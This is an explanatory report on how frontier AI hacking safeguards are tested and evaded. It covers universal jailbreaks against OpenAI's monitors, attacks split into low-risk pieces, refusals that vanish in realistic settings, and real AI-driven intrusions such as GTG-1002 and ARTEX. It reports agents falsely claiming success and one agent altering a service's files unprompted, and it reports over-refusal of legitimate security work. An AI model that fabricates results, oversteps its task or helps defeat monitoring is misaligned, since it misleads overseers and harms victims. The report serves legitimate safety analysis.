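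Anthropic's equivalent is Project Glasswing, the programme for partners with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which corsummit.netlify.app (2026) describes as a direct competitor to Daybreak. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that Anthropic widened access to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries in June, and that outsiders had got in before then. If that is right, limiting access to a short list of partners didn't keep everyone else out. A small programme is easier to supervise, but an intruder who gets in may reach a model with few other restrictions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also keeps its most capable hacking configurations behind a separate access tier.

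All of these programmes inconvenience the people they are meant to help. In February, OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to join Trusted Access. By September, anyone who regularly had to demonstrate that a flaw was real needed to join a similar programme, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of Daybreak organizations. Membership didn't always solve the problem. Security researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, the company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, says GPT-5.5-Cyber's successor finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks. OpenAI published his comment to promote the product, but it gives some idea of what defenders lose while they wait for access.

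### The risks OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's case for releasing these models doesn't depend on any single layer of safeguards being reliable, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and the attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If the February monitor had an independent 11.2% chance of missing each harmful response, it would miss three in a row about 0.14% of the time.

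A universal jailbreak, one method that works across many different requests, would defeat this argument because the misses would no longer be independent. OpenAI accepted in February that undiscovered universal jailbreaks might exist, and outside testers found some in the safeguards of both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6. OpenAI considered the risk small enough partly because its monitoring could still catch a user who had got past the model's refusals. Monitoring helps less if the same jailbreak also evades it. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together.

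An attacker might also split a campaign into pieces that each look low-risk. OpenAI calls this risk "under-studied". It is harder to fix than a jailbreak, because the monitor could classify every piece correctly and still miss the campaign. Monitoring across conversations should help, but less if the attacker spreads the work over several accounts or does part of it with another company's model.

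The other risks OpenAI lists come from judging people and classifying requests. A criminal might pass the vetting for trusted access, and a banned user might return under a new name. Experts sometimes disagree about which category a request belongs in, so for some requests there is no agreed answer for a monitor to match. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, and the rival's hacker could finish attacking Harrow before reviewers reached the hacker's account.

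## How are the safeguards tested, and what do the tests find?

If GPT-5.3-Codex refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can reword it and try again, so testers need to know both how often the safeguards stop harmful requests and how much work it takes to get past them. OpenAI measures the first with prepared requests and the second by having people and AI systems attack the safeguards. These test attacks exposed many weaknesses before the February 2026 launch, and OpenAI still released the model.

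### Refusal rates on prepared requests

In the simplest test, the model answers a fixed set of requests, and the tester counts how often its answers follow the developer's policy. The test is easy to repeat, so it works well for comparing one model with the next. OpenAI built its set for GPT-5.3-Codex from real users' conversations and artificial ones, using the artificial ones to cover attacks that are rare in real traffic. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex did. It was slightly less likely to follow the policy than the general GPT-5.2, but more helpful with legitimate security work.

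A harder version of the test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI had AI systems write jailbreaks against its older models, then tried them on newer models. It switched off the monitors it uses in production, so the results in its system card for Astra cover only the model's own refusals.

| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
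|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9% to 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9% to 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4% to 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8% to 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |

Astra complied with 8.5% of the prompts, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because the attacking systems had targeted its predecessors. Astra might also have done well because it was trained on similar attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system that had supplied no training data.

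GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, scored higher than the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Like the monitor's recall, a refusal rate means little without a count of false alarms, which here are harmless requests that the model refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured both when it tested Astra's biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

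### Refusals that disappear in realistic settings

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the setting. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American models on tasks that involved attacking flawed web pages. The researchers, from the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, chose four fields where they think an AI agent should always refuse such work: government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. Each model worked as an agent in OpenAI's Codex harness and attempted each of twenty tasks five times.

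In the simpler setting, the models saw crude dummy pages under a real organisation's web address, and five of the eight models refused 85% to 100% of the time. In the production-like setting, they saw the organisation's real website, to which the researchers had added realistic flawed pages on their own computers. Six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 21.

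Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time in the simpler setting and never in the realistic one. It should have done the reverse, since an attack on an obvious dummy harms nobody. Jones and colleagues wanted the models to inspect the target, recognise it as real and then refuse, which happened in 18 of 800 runs.

When the researchers stopped the runs after the models' first look at the website and asked what it was, six of the eight models usually identified it as a real site. The wording of the tasks may explain part of the drop, because it often appeared as a reason in the models' answers when the researchers asked why they had gone ahead.

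The study covers only web flaws, and its OpenAI models are older than GPT-5.3-Codex. It also counts only the models' own refusals, so it doesn't show whether a monitor or an account review would have stopped the user later. But it is a good reason to distrust any single refusal rate, including Astra's 91.5%, because a tester could have reported Sonnet 4.5's rate as either 100% or 0%, depending on the setting.

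### Two campaigns against the February monitor

In red-teaming, people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. OpenAI ran two red-teaming campaigns, totaling 3,526 hours, before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The testers attacked the reasoning monitor while it was attached to earlier models, first GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and then GPT-5.2-Codex by January, and not to GPT-5.3-Codex itself. In this setup, the monitor blocked whatever it classed as dangerous.

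In the first campaign, OpenAI gave the testers six harmful requests and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all six. A method that worked on four or five counted as a partial success.

| Campaign | Hours | Submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | 1,375 | 21 | 6 complete, 14 partial |
| Individual misses | 2,151 | 279 | 132 confirmed |

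The testers spent an average of 229 hours per complete jailbreak. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups succeeded faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found no universal jailbreak. The safeguards may therefore be a serious obstacle for amateurs but a modest one for experts.

A complete jailbreak might not work on a seventh request. By the earlier formula for repeated successes, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The testers also knew the six requests in advance and could adjust their methods to them. An AI model, GPT-5.2, graded the results, so some grades may be wrong.

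In the second campaign, the testers looked for individual requests or answers that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. Two experts had to agree before a report counted as a miss. They confirmed slightly under half of the reports, which came to about one miss for every 16 hours of work. In the other cases, the monitor may have been right, or the experts may have disagreed about what the policy forbids.

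The 132 misses don't give a miss rate, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful requests the monitor blocked during the same testing. They are more useful as examples that OpenAI can add to its prepared requests to check whether the next version of the monitor catches them.

OpenAI changed the monitor's settings a few times during the campaigns and has since changed parts of the policy, so the monitor that protected real users wasn't exactly the one the testers attacked. OpenAI expected the switch to a newer Codex model to make little difference to the results. That seems reasonable for how well the monitor recognises dangerous content, but the same jailbreak would help an attacker more if the newer model were better at hacking.

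### AISI's ten hours

Two government bodies also received early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined what the model could do and used it to find previously unknown software flaws. AISI attacked the safeguards. OpenAI says the model AISI tested had the reasoning monitor attached and set to block, but doesn't name that model.

AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. On a set of harmful requests that OpenAI supplied, it achieved a pass@200 of 0.778. In other words, the chance of getting at least one forbidden answer in 200 tries averaged 77.8% across the requests. (The monitor's recall on user requests, also 77.8%, is an unrelated figure.)

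AISI's ten hours is far below the average of 229 hours in OpenAI's campaign, but the standards for success were different. OpenAI's testers needed a method that consistently worked on six requests, while AISI allowed up to 200 tries at each request.

AISI's testers may also have known more than an ordinary attacker would. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of them, internal policy guidance and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some protections so AISI could examine the others separately. If AISI had similar help with the hacking safeguards, an equally skilled outsider would probably need more than ten hours.

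#### What retries do to the odds

If every request is equally hard and every try is independent, the chance of success on one try is:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.778)^(1/200) ≈ 0.75%

An attacker would then need 133 tries on average to get one forbidden answer. OpenAI can stop an account that triggers too many flags, and the table shows how much a limit on tries would help.

| Tries before the account is stopped | Chance of at least one forbidden answer |
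|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 200 | 78% |

Suppose the rival's hacker, attacking Harrow Freight's booking site, loses the account after 20 tries. The hacker has a 14% chance of getting one forbidden answer and only about a 1% chance of getting two, and a real intrusion would probably take many more than two such answers.

The expected number of forbidden answers is the number of tries multiplied by the chance of success on each. The model's refusals and the monitor reduce the chance per try, and account reviews reduce the number of tries. So a layer that an expert can beat within 200 tries may still be useful if another layer stops the expert after 20.

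However, some requests are almost certainly harder than others. At the extreme, the jailbreak could work on the first try for 77.8% of requests and never work for the rest. The pass@200 would be the same, but a limit of 20 tries would make no difference. For a less extreme case, suppose the jailbreak works 10% of the time on three requests in ten and about 0.57% of the time on the others. The pass@200 is still 77.8%, and the average chance of success within 20 tries is 34%.

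If the attacker keeps repeating the same method, any difference in difficulty raises the success rate for 20 tries, so 14% is the most favourable figure for OpenAI that fits AISI's result. The true figure could be anywhere between 14% and 77.8%. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing AISI's success rates for one try and for 20 tries, which would not help an attacker.

The account limit may also be weaker in practice than in this calculation. Someone with ten accounts is back to 200 tries, and slow reviews could allow more than 20 on each. The calculation treats each forbidden answer as a separate problem, but an attacker who has succeeded once may be able to get more forbidden answers in the same conversation.

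AISI's later test of GPT-5.5 makes that last possibility look more serious. According to Digital Watch, AISI found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI provided. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. AISI had now beaten the safeguards of two launches, but the two tests don't show that the safeguards had got worse since February, because the requests and the number of tries may have differed.

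### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks found in its campaigns weren't serious enough to block the release and said it would fix them. It gave these main reasons for accepting the risk of other jailbreaks: universal jailbreaks are hard to find, users who find one still face monitoring and enforcement, and its bug bounty and rapid-response programmes can deal with those that become public.

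The strength of the first reason depends on who the attacker is. Hundreds of hours of work might discourage someone who wants to rob a haulage company, but a government or a large criminal group can easily put in that much work. The February safeguards were aimed mainly at such groups.

The second reason is weaker if a jailbreak also evades the monitor, as the jailbreaks from the first campaign did. But failed attempts can leave evidence, so anyone using AISI's jailbreak should be easy to notice if it fails more than a hundred times for each success. OpenAI's argument is therefore fairly strong against jailbreaks that usually fail, but weak against those that usually work.

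A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It continues after release, when the whole product is in use and far more people are trying to break it. But it reveals only what people choose to report, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. A month without reports could mean that the safeguards are good or that few people looked. OpenAI cited its bounty as a reason to accept the risk, but the system card gives no results from it.

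### What testers found in Astra's safeguards

By September, AI systems were doing much of the attacking in these tests. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That estimate covers only the computing for Astra's responses, not for the attacking systems. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming also used Astra's written reasoning and the company's internal policies, which customers can't see.

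These searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing those protections. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them hard to find.

OpenAI also ran regression tests, which retried old jailbreaks to check that they still failed. All did, with no material exceptions, and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits. Such tests can catch a mistake that lets an old jailbreak work again, but by design they can't find a new kind of attack.

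In another set of tests, an attacking system talks to the model, adapts to its answers and can start again several times. The model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Astra did better than earlier models, although OpenAI hadn't used these attacking systems to train it.

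Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked an attempt, which made it easier to look for weak points. OpenAI reports that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria, but doesn't say how many hours they spent.

Those criteria are stricter than the ones from February, when a jailbreak counted if it produced forbidden content. For Astra, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak gave access to forbidden help, then used ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's hacking ability survived. The second step makes sense because a jailbreak can leave a model cooperative but confused or less competent, and so less useful to a criminal. Because OpenAI added this step, the fall from six complete jailbreaks to none doesn't measure how much the safeguards improved. Some of the private testers may have got forbidden answers that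 OpenAI considered harmless in practice.

OpenAI does not report any government attempt to jailbreak Astra's hacking safeguards. AISI examined Astra for the launch, but its contributions to the system card cover other topics, such as how easily humans can monitor the model's reasoning. The private organisations had long worked with OpenAI, and their familiarity with its systems may have helped them. A government team would still have been a useful check, especially after AISI's earlier successes.

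Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by making the models refuse more high-risk requests, which left them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly, but considers it only partly fixed. The two launches were eleven weeks apart, so a safeguard result can go out of date about as quickly as a capability score.

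### Nobody knows what a determined user can do

AISI switched off the safeguards when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy, to find out what the models could do. Testers usually examine safeguards by sending a list of harmful requests and checking whether the system blocks them. Both approaches are sensible, but neither covers the situation that matters most to Harrow, in which a determined user tries to carry out a whole attack with the product OpenAI sells.

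Multiplying the two kinds of result doesn't show how often attackers would succeed against a model with safeguards. If a model completes an attack every time without safeguards, and 8.5% of jailbreak prompts get past its refusals, it doesn't follow that 8.5% of attackers would succeed. The true figure could be much lower if an attack needs many forbidden answers, because any one of them may alert the monitor. It could also be higher if attackers can do most of the work through permitted requests and need a jailbreak only once, or if they do the forbidden part by hand or with another company's model.

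OpenAI came closest to combining the two when it tried previously reported jailbreaks on ExploitBench with Astra's safeguards switched on. To succeed, a jailbreak had to get the model to produce a working exploit, not just a forbidden answer. None of them met OpenAI's standard. This is better evidence than a refusal rate, but the test covered only one stage of an attack and only jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about.

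A full test would use the ordinary product, with the same monitors, account rules and human reviewers that customers face. OpenAI would have to give permission, but its reviewers shouldn't know which accounts belonged to the testers. If OpenAI banned a tester, the ban would count as a result, and the tester would have to spend part of a fixed budget on another account to continue.

The testers would also need a realistic target they had permission to attack, preferably one with active defenders. They would start with a goal, such as stealing Harrow's bid, instead of a list of requests. They could use permitted help, jailbreaks, their own skills and other tools in any combination. The researchers would record how far each tester got, when the first flag appeared and how much damage the tester could have done before OpenAI intervened.

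Comparison groups would be just as important. For example, twelve people could attempt the attack with the ordinary product, twelve with the same model and no safeguards, twelve with the best open-weight model, and twelve with no AI model at all. If nine succeeded without safeguards, two with the ordinary product and two with the open-weight model, the safeguards would have removed nearly all the advantage OpenAI's model would give an attacker. If six succeeded with the ordinary product, much of that advantage would remain. A fifth group could do authorised security work on the same network, to measure how often the safeguards hinder honest users.

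The result would depend on the testers' skill, and groups of twelve could reveal only large differences. A model might also behave differently if it suspected the target was a simulation, as Astra often did in AISI's tests. But the time required is a weak excuse for not trying. If each of the sixty people worked a 40-hour week, the test would take 2,400 hours, about two-thirds of what OpenAI's red-teamers spent on a single monitor before February's launch.

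## What have real attacks shown that the tests did not?

Spies and criminals have already tried to use AI models to carry out whole attacks on real organisations, with whatever tools they could get. These attacks were not experiments, so the records have large gaps. But the records cover conditions that AISI and OpenAI mostly left out of their tests, including staff who might notice an intruder and attackers who could give up on a difficult target and try another.

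### About thirty targets in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation carried out with Claude Code and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

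The group had built software that gave Claude standard hacking tools and kept track of each attack. Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. The operators still approved the important steps: exploiting a weakness, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding what data to take.

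Those approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's time was about 3% to 6% of Claude's, assuming that the low ends of each pair of ranges go together and so do the high ends. This is a supervised attack on the ladder of automation, though Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators rejected a proposal.

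The operators also had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The problem hardly affects CTF scores, since a program rejects false flags at once, but real networks have no such check.

GTG-1002 succeeded against some of its targets months before any model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. This was possible because people made the main decisions in GTG-1002's attacks, and the group could fail against most of its targets and still succeed against others, while AISI gave each model one network and no human help. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still do most of the work in a successful one.

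### What 832 banned accounts were doing

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Most accounts therefore belong on the lowest levels of the ladder, where the AI system gives advice or completes a single task and people do the rest.

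Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this increase. Their scoring gives extra weight to activities such as moving between machines, so their finding that people who use AI for this are especially risky partly reflects how they calculate the score.

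Users' skill made little difference to how many techniques they tried. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings on the trade site IT-Online, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30 and received the maximum risk score, although several low-risk users had tried more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude link the stages of an attack.

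Other attackers were using similar software by the middle of 2026. In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about a suspected Chinese group that had used a framework with several agents to look for flaws while targeting Asian technology companies. In July, the *AI Security Report 2026* from the Israeli security company Check Point (Check Point Research, 2026) reported that AI was doing hands-on work in live intrusions, including a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies.

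### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own agentic offensive framework, which is software that uses language models to run stages of an attack with little human input. From July 2026, attackers could download one called ARTEX, which a developer known as Autumn-27 had published for authorised security testing. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the user connects one and sets a target and a goal. A group of agents then plans the work, carries it out and reports back.

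Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October because of the attacks, but copies were already circulating. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). ARTEX has rules for keeping agents within an authorised target, but *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports a warning from the EU's cybersecurity service that the software doesn't technically enforce them.

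On 13 November, the FBI issued a notice saying that attackers had used the ARTEX framework since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and many other organisations. It said some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the FBI also warned that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* says that the notice summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents, so the notice doesn't independently confirm those reports.

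On 25 November, Microsoft named four Chinese and two North Korean groups that it had seen using the ARTEX framework. Microsoft emphasised that ARTEX uses existing tools and introduces no new attack techniques.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached the same conclusion on 30 November. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, quotes it as saying these frameworks let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale" without changing their methods or the flaws they target. CISA had itself responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, so its alert is stronger evidence than the FBI's summary. But CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name the federal agencies affected.

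#### How many ConnectWise customers did the attackers reach?

The most widely reported ARTEX attack began at ConnectWise, an American company that sells software to IT providers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers got control of the credentials that ConnectWise's cloud applications used to connect to its customers' Microsoft 365 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's area of the service).

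Microsoft reported attempted sign-ins at more than 2250 tenants, and the FBI's Dallas office later described them as "attempted authentication", according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). Huntress, a security company that investigated the attack, identified at least 162 tenants as compromised (iAfrica, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's account of the FBI notice is therefore misleading when it says that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2250 downstream tenants".

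The count of 162 was an early one. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Huntress had confirmed those cases by 16 October. A day later, Huntress had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and more than 300 of the sign-ins had succeeded. If each success was at a different tenant, the attackers got into at least 30% of the tenants they tried. The true total is unknown, and Microsoft warned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attackers saw or took any data.

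With the stolen ConnectWise credentials, the attackers made just over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or somewhat more than 50 a minute. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group tried the 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". That figure needs correcting, because it matches the peak of a separate attempt to guess passwords at eight organisations, which failed more than 151,000 times and never succeeded.

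It is also unclear how much of this attack needed AI. Huntress thought the way it moved steadily through an ordered list of tenants looked like "a script working from a target list", and a script can run without a language model. The decisive step was stealing the credentials, and how the attackers did that is still unknown.

#### What did the operators still do?

CrowdStrike, another security company, published more about the people behind a campaign by a Chinese spying group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese during the intrusions, such as which passwords to extract and which machines to look for. A CrowdStrike executive said a person typing commands usually manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed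 1,500.

The number of victims is again disputed. CrowdStrike confirmed nine organisations where the attackers continued their work after breaking in, but told a reporter that about 140 were compromised. That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

Check Point could watch operators even more closely because ten ARTEX users had left their databases open to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes an operator who spent about two weeks attacking ten businesses that sign iPhone apps, hoping to steal certificates. The operator mostly asked questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents stole more than 300 certificates and their passwords, but only three passed every check and could be used to sign any app. Check Point estimates that the models cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 for each fully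 usable certificate.

Another operator set AI agents 292 goals, mostly about stealing cryptocurrency, and gave no further prompts. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and found serious flaws, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a server had replied "success", although the attacker's wallet was empty. Claude had made similar false claims in GTG-1002's campaign a year earlier, but operators were there to check them.

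| Attack | What people still did | Closest level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 832 accounts | Nearly everything after the preparation | Advice or single task |
| GTG-1002 | Chose targets, approved important steps, checked results | Supervised attack |
| Vapor Panda | Gave instructions during the intrusions | Supervised attack |
| Storm-0940 | Not known in detail | Unclear |
| Certificate thefts | Set the goal, asked about progress, adjusted priorities | Nearly end-to-end |
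| Cryptocurrency campaign | Set the goals | End-to-end attempts that failed |

Rohit Nambiar, a Google threat analyst quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, said there was "no evidence that fully autonomous (aka human out of the loop) is here yet". The certificate thefts are nearly a counterexample, because nobody guided the individual steps, but the operator kept watch and changed priorities. The cryptocurrency campaign ran without anyone in the loop but never achieved its purpose. None of these cases is as clear an example of end-to-end automation as Zero Energy.

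In a smaller episode, an agent looking into a cryptocurrency wallet found exposed cloud credentials that let it change the files a service distributed to its customers. Nobody had told it to attack the service in this way, but it decided to make a change and checked that the change had worked. Someone later restored the original file, and Check Point found no sign that the operator had profited.

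### Speed instead of stealth

AISI couldn't tell from its ranges whether models would avoid detection. The autumn attacks suggest that for many victims, avoiding detection may not matter, because defenders may be too slow to respond even when they notice an attack. ARTEX is easy to notice because, according to iTnews, it leaves its own name in files and accounts and fills logs with hundreds of entries through trial and error. But Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a system takes an hour.

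The formula used earlier for Zero Energy gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a security team takes four hours on average to stop an intruder, an attack that needs three hours has a 47% chance of finishing first (e^(−3/4) ≈ 0.47). If the team takes a day, the chance is 88%. These figures overstate the attackers' chances, because three hours is the time in some of their fastest cases. It also covers only the period until they gained privileged access, and attackers at Harrow Freight would still have to find the bid after that.

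### Did the tests look at the wrong targets?

In 2026, the most demanding tests measured whether the strongest models could break into hardened systems. But the FBI found that ARTEX was particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and staff tools. Skilled hackers used to be too scarce to spend days on a small company's forgotten website. Roth argues that cheap agents can spend that time, so obscurity no longer protects anyone.

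A cheap model can make such attacks worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 DeepSeek runs. If Opus succeeded 60% of the time against one kind of target, DeepSeek would need a success rate of 0.84% to match Opus's break-ins per dollar. This assumes that the attacker has plenty of targets and loses nothing by failing.

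Attackers may also use far more tokens than testers do. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, 14 times the total AISI allowed for a run on The Last Ones. The comparison is rough, because agents that keep rereading the same notes use many more tokens without doing much more work. At the prices implied by Check Point's estimate for the certificate thefts, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $27 to $58.

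However, the tests had already detected the underlying abilities. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit most of the known web flaws in CVE-Bench, and in the summer AISI reported that open-weight models were only months behind. OpenAI later retired CVE-Bench, which made sense for comparing its own new models, but a test can stop being useful to the leading developer just as models that cost almost nothing gain the ability it measures.

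The tests measure how often a model defeats one target, but not how many targets one person can attack in a week. Booz Allen had warned in August that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk". A better test would give a novice a cheap model, a framework and a small budget, and have them attack a hundred simulated small companies with ordinary security. The testers would count the companies compromised, the minutes of human work and the false claims of success.

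OpenAI's High threshold is about removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, and the autumn attackers seem to have removed some of them with models much cheaper than OpenAI's best. OpenAI could fairly defend its choice of tests by replying that its framework concerns severe harm, and that none of these attacks came near that level. The attacks on South Korean banks exposed personal data on about 67,000 people, which is serious but far below it.

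### Which models did the attackers choose?

According to the FBI, attackers mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because of the models' balance of capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails". Check Point found the same pattern in its ten databases, three of which had American models set up. The only guardrails it saw in action were those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator responded by switching to more permissive Chinese models.

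The FBI's statement about models may not be separate evidence, since the FBI was summarising earlier reports and could have relied largely on Check Point's ten databases, a small sample of careless users. The person who attacked the South Korean banks mixed models, relying mainly on DeepSeek but also running Claude Code and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026).

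Some attackers used other people's accounts. Amazon found that for about a month from 3 October, ARTEX agents searched the internet for exposed access keys to AI models. The agents checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool. The accounts behind those keys then paid for the models that searched for more. The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents hadn't necessarily breached all of them.

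Stolen keys weaken safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. If Harrow's IT contractor leaves a key exposed, a thief's requests appear to come from a customer with a real name and a history of honest work. Suspending the account punishes the contractor, and the thief moves on to another stolen key. The developer can still refuse dangerous requests, whoever sends them. A sudden change in how a customer uses the model is also a useful warning.

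### What one company's safeguards can still do

An attacker whose request is refused can also switch to an open-weight model. AISI measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both released in 2026, were 4 to 7 months behind. Models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

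Users can often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after a few repeat attempts.

The lag is only an estimate. AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrated them slightly. But its results for simulated networks come from only a few ranges, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model. AISI also says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight developers will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027, towards the early end of the NCSC's forecast.

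One company's safeguards therefore probably prevent very little harm from attacks on poorly secured systems. Opus 5.5's guardrails worked as Anthropic intended, but the attacker continued with another model. Even if every American developer had similar safeguards, these attackers could still use the models they preferred.

The case for safeguards is stronger for the best models. No known ARTEX attack involved anything like Astra's ability to find new flaws in a hardened browser or take over a network like Zero Energy. As long as attackers can't get that ability elsewhere, withholding it protects the organisations that cheap agents can't yet break into, even if the protection lasts only 4 to 7 months.

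Safeguards can also reveal attacks. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because it ran the model, and it banned the group's accounts as it identified them over ten days. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way when it runs on a private computer. But many Chinese models are also available as online services. Check Point based its cost estimate on DeepSeek's own prices, and if the certificate thief was using DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have monitored and banned the account as Anthropic did. In that case, the attack relied on a provider's weak controls as much as on open weights.

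### An attack that nobody ordered

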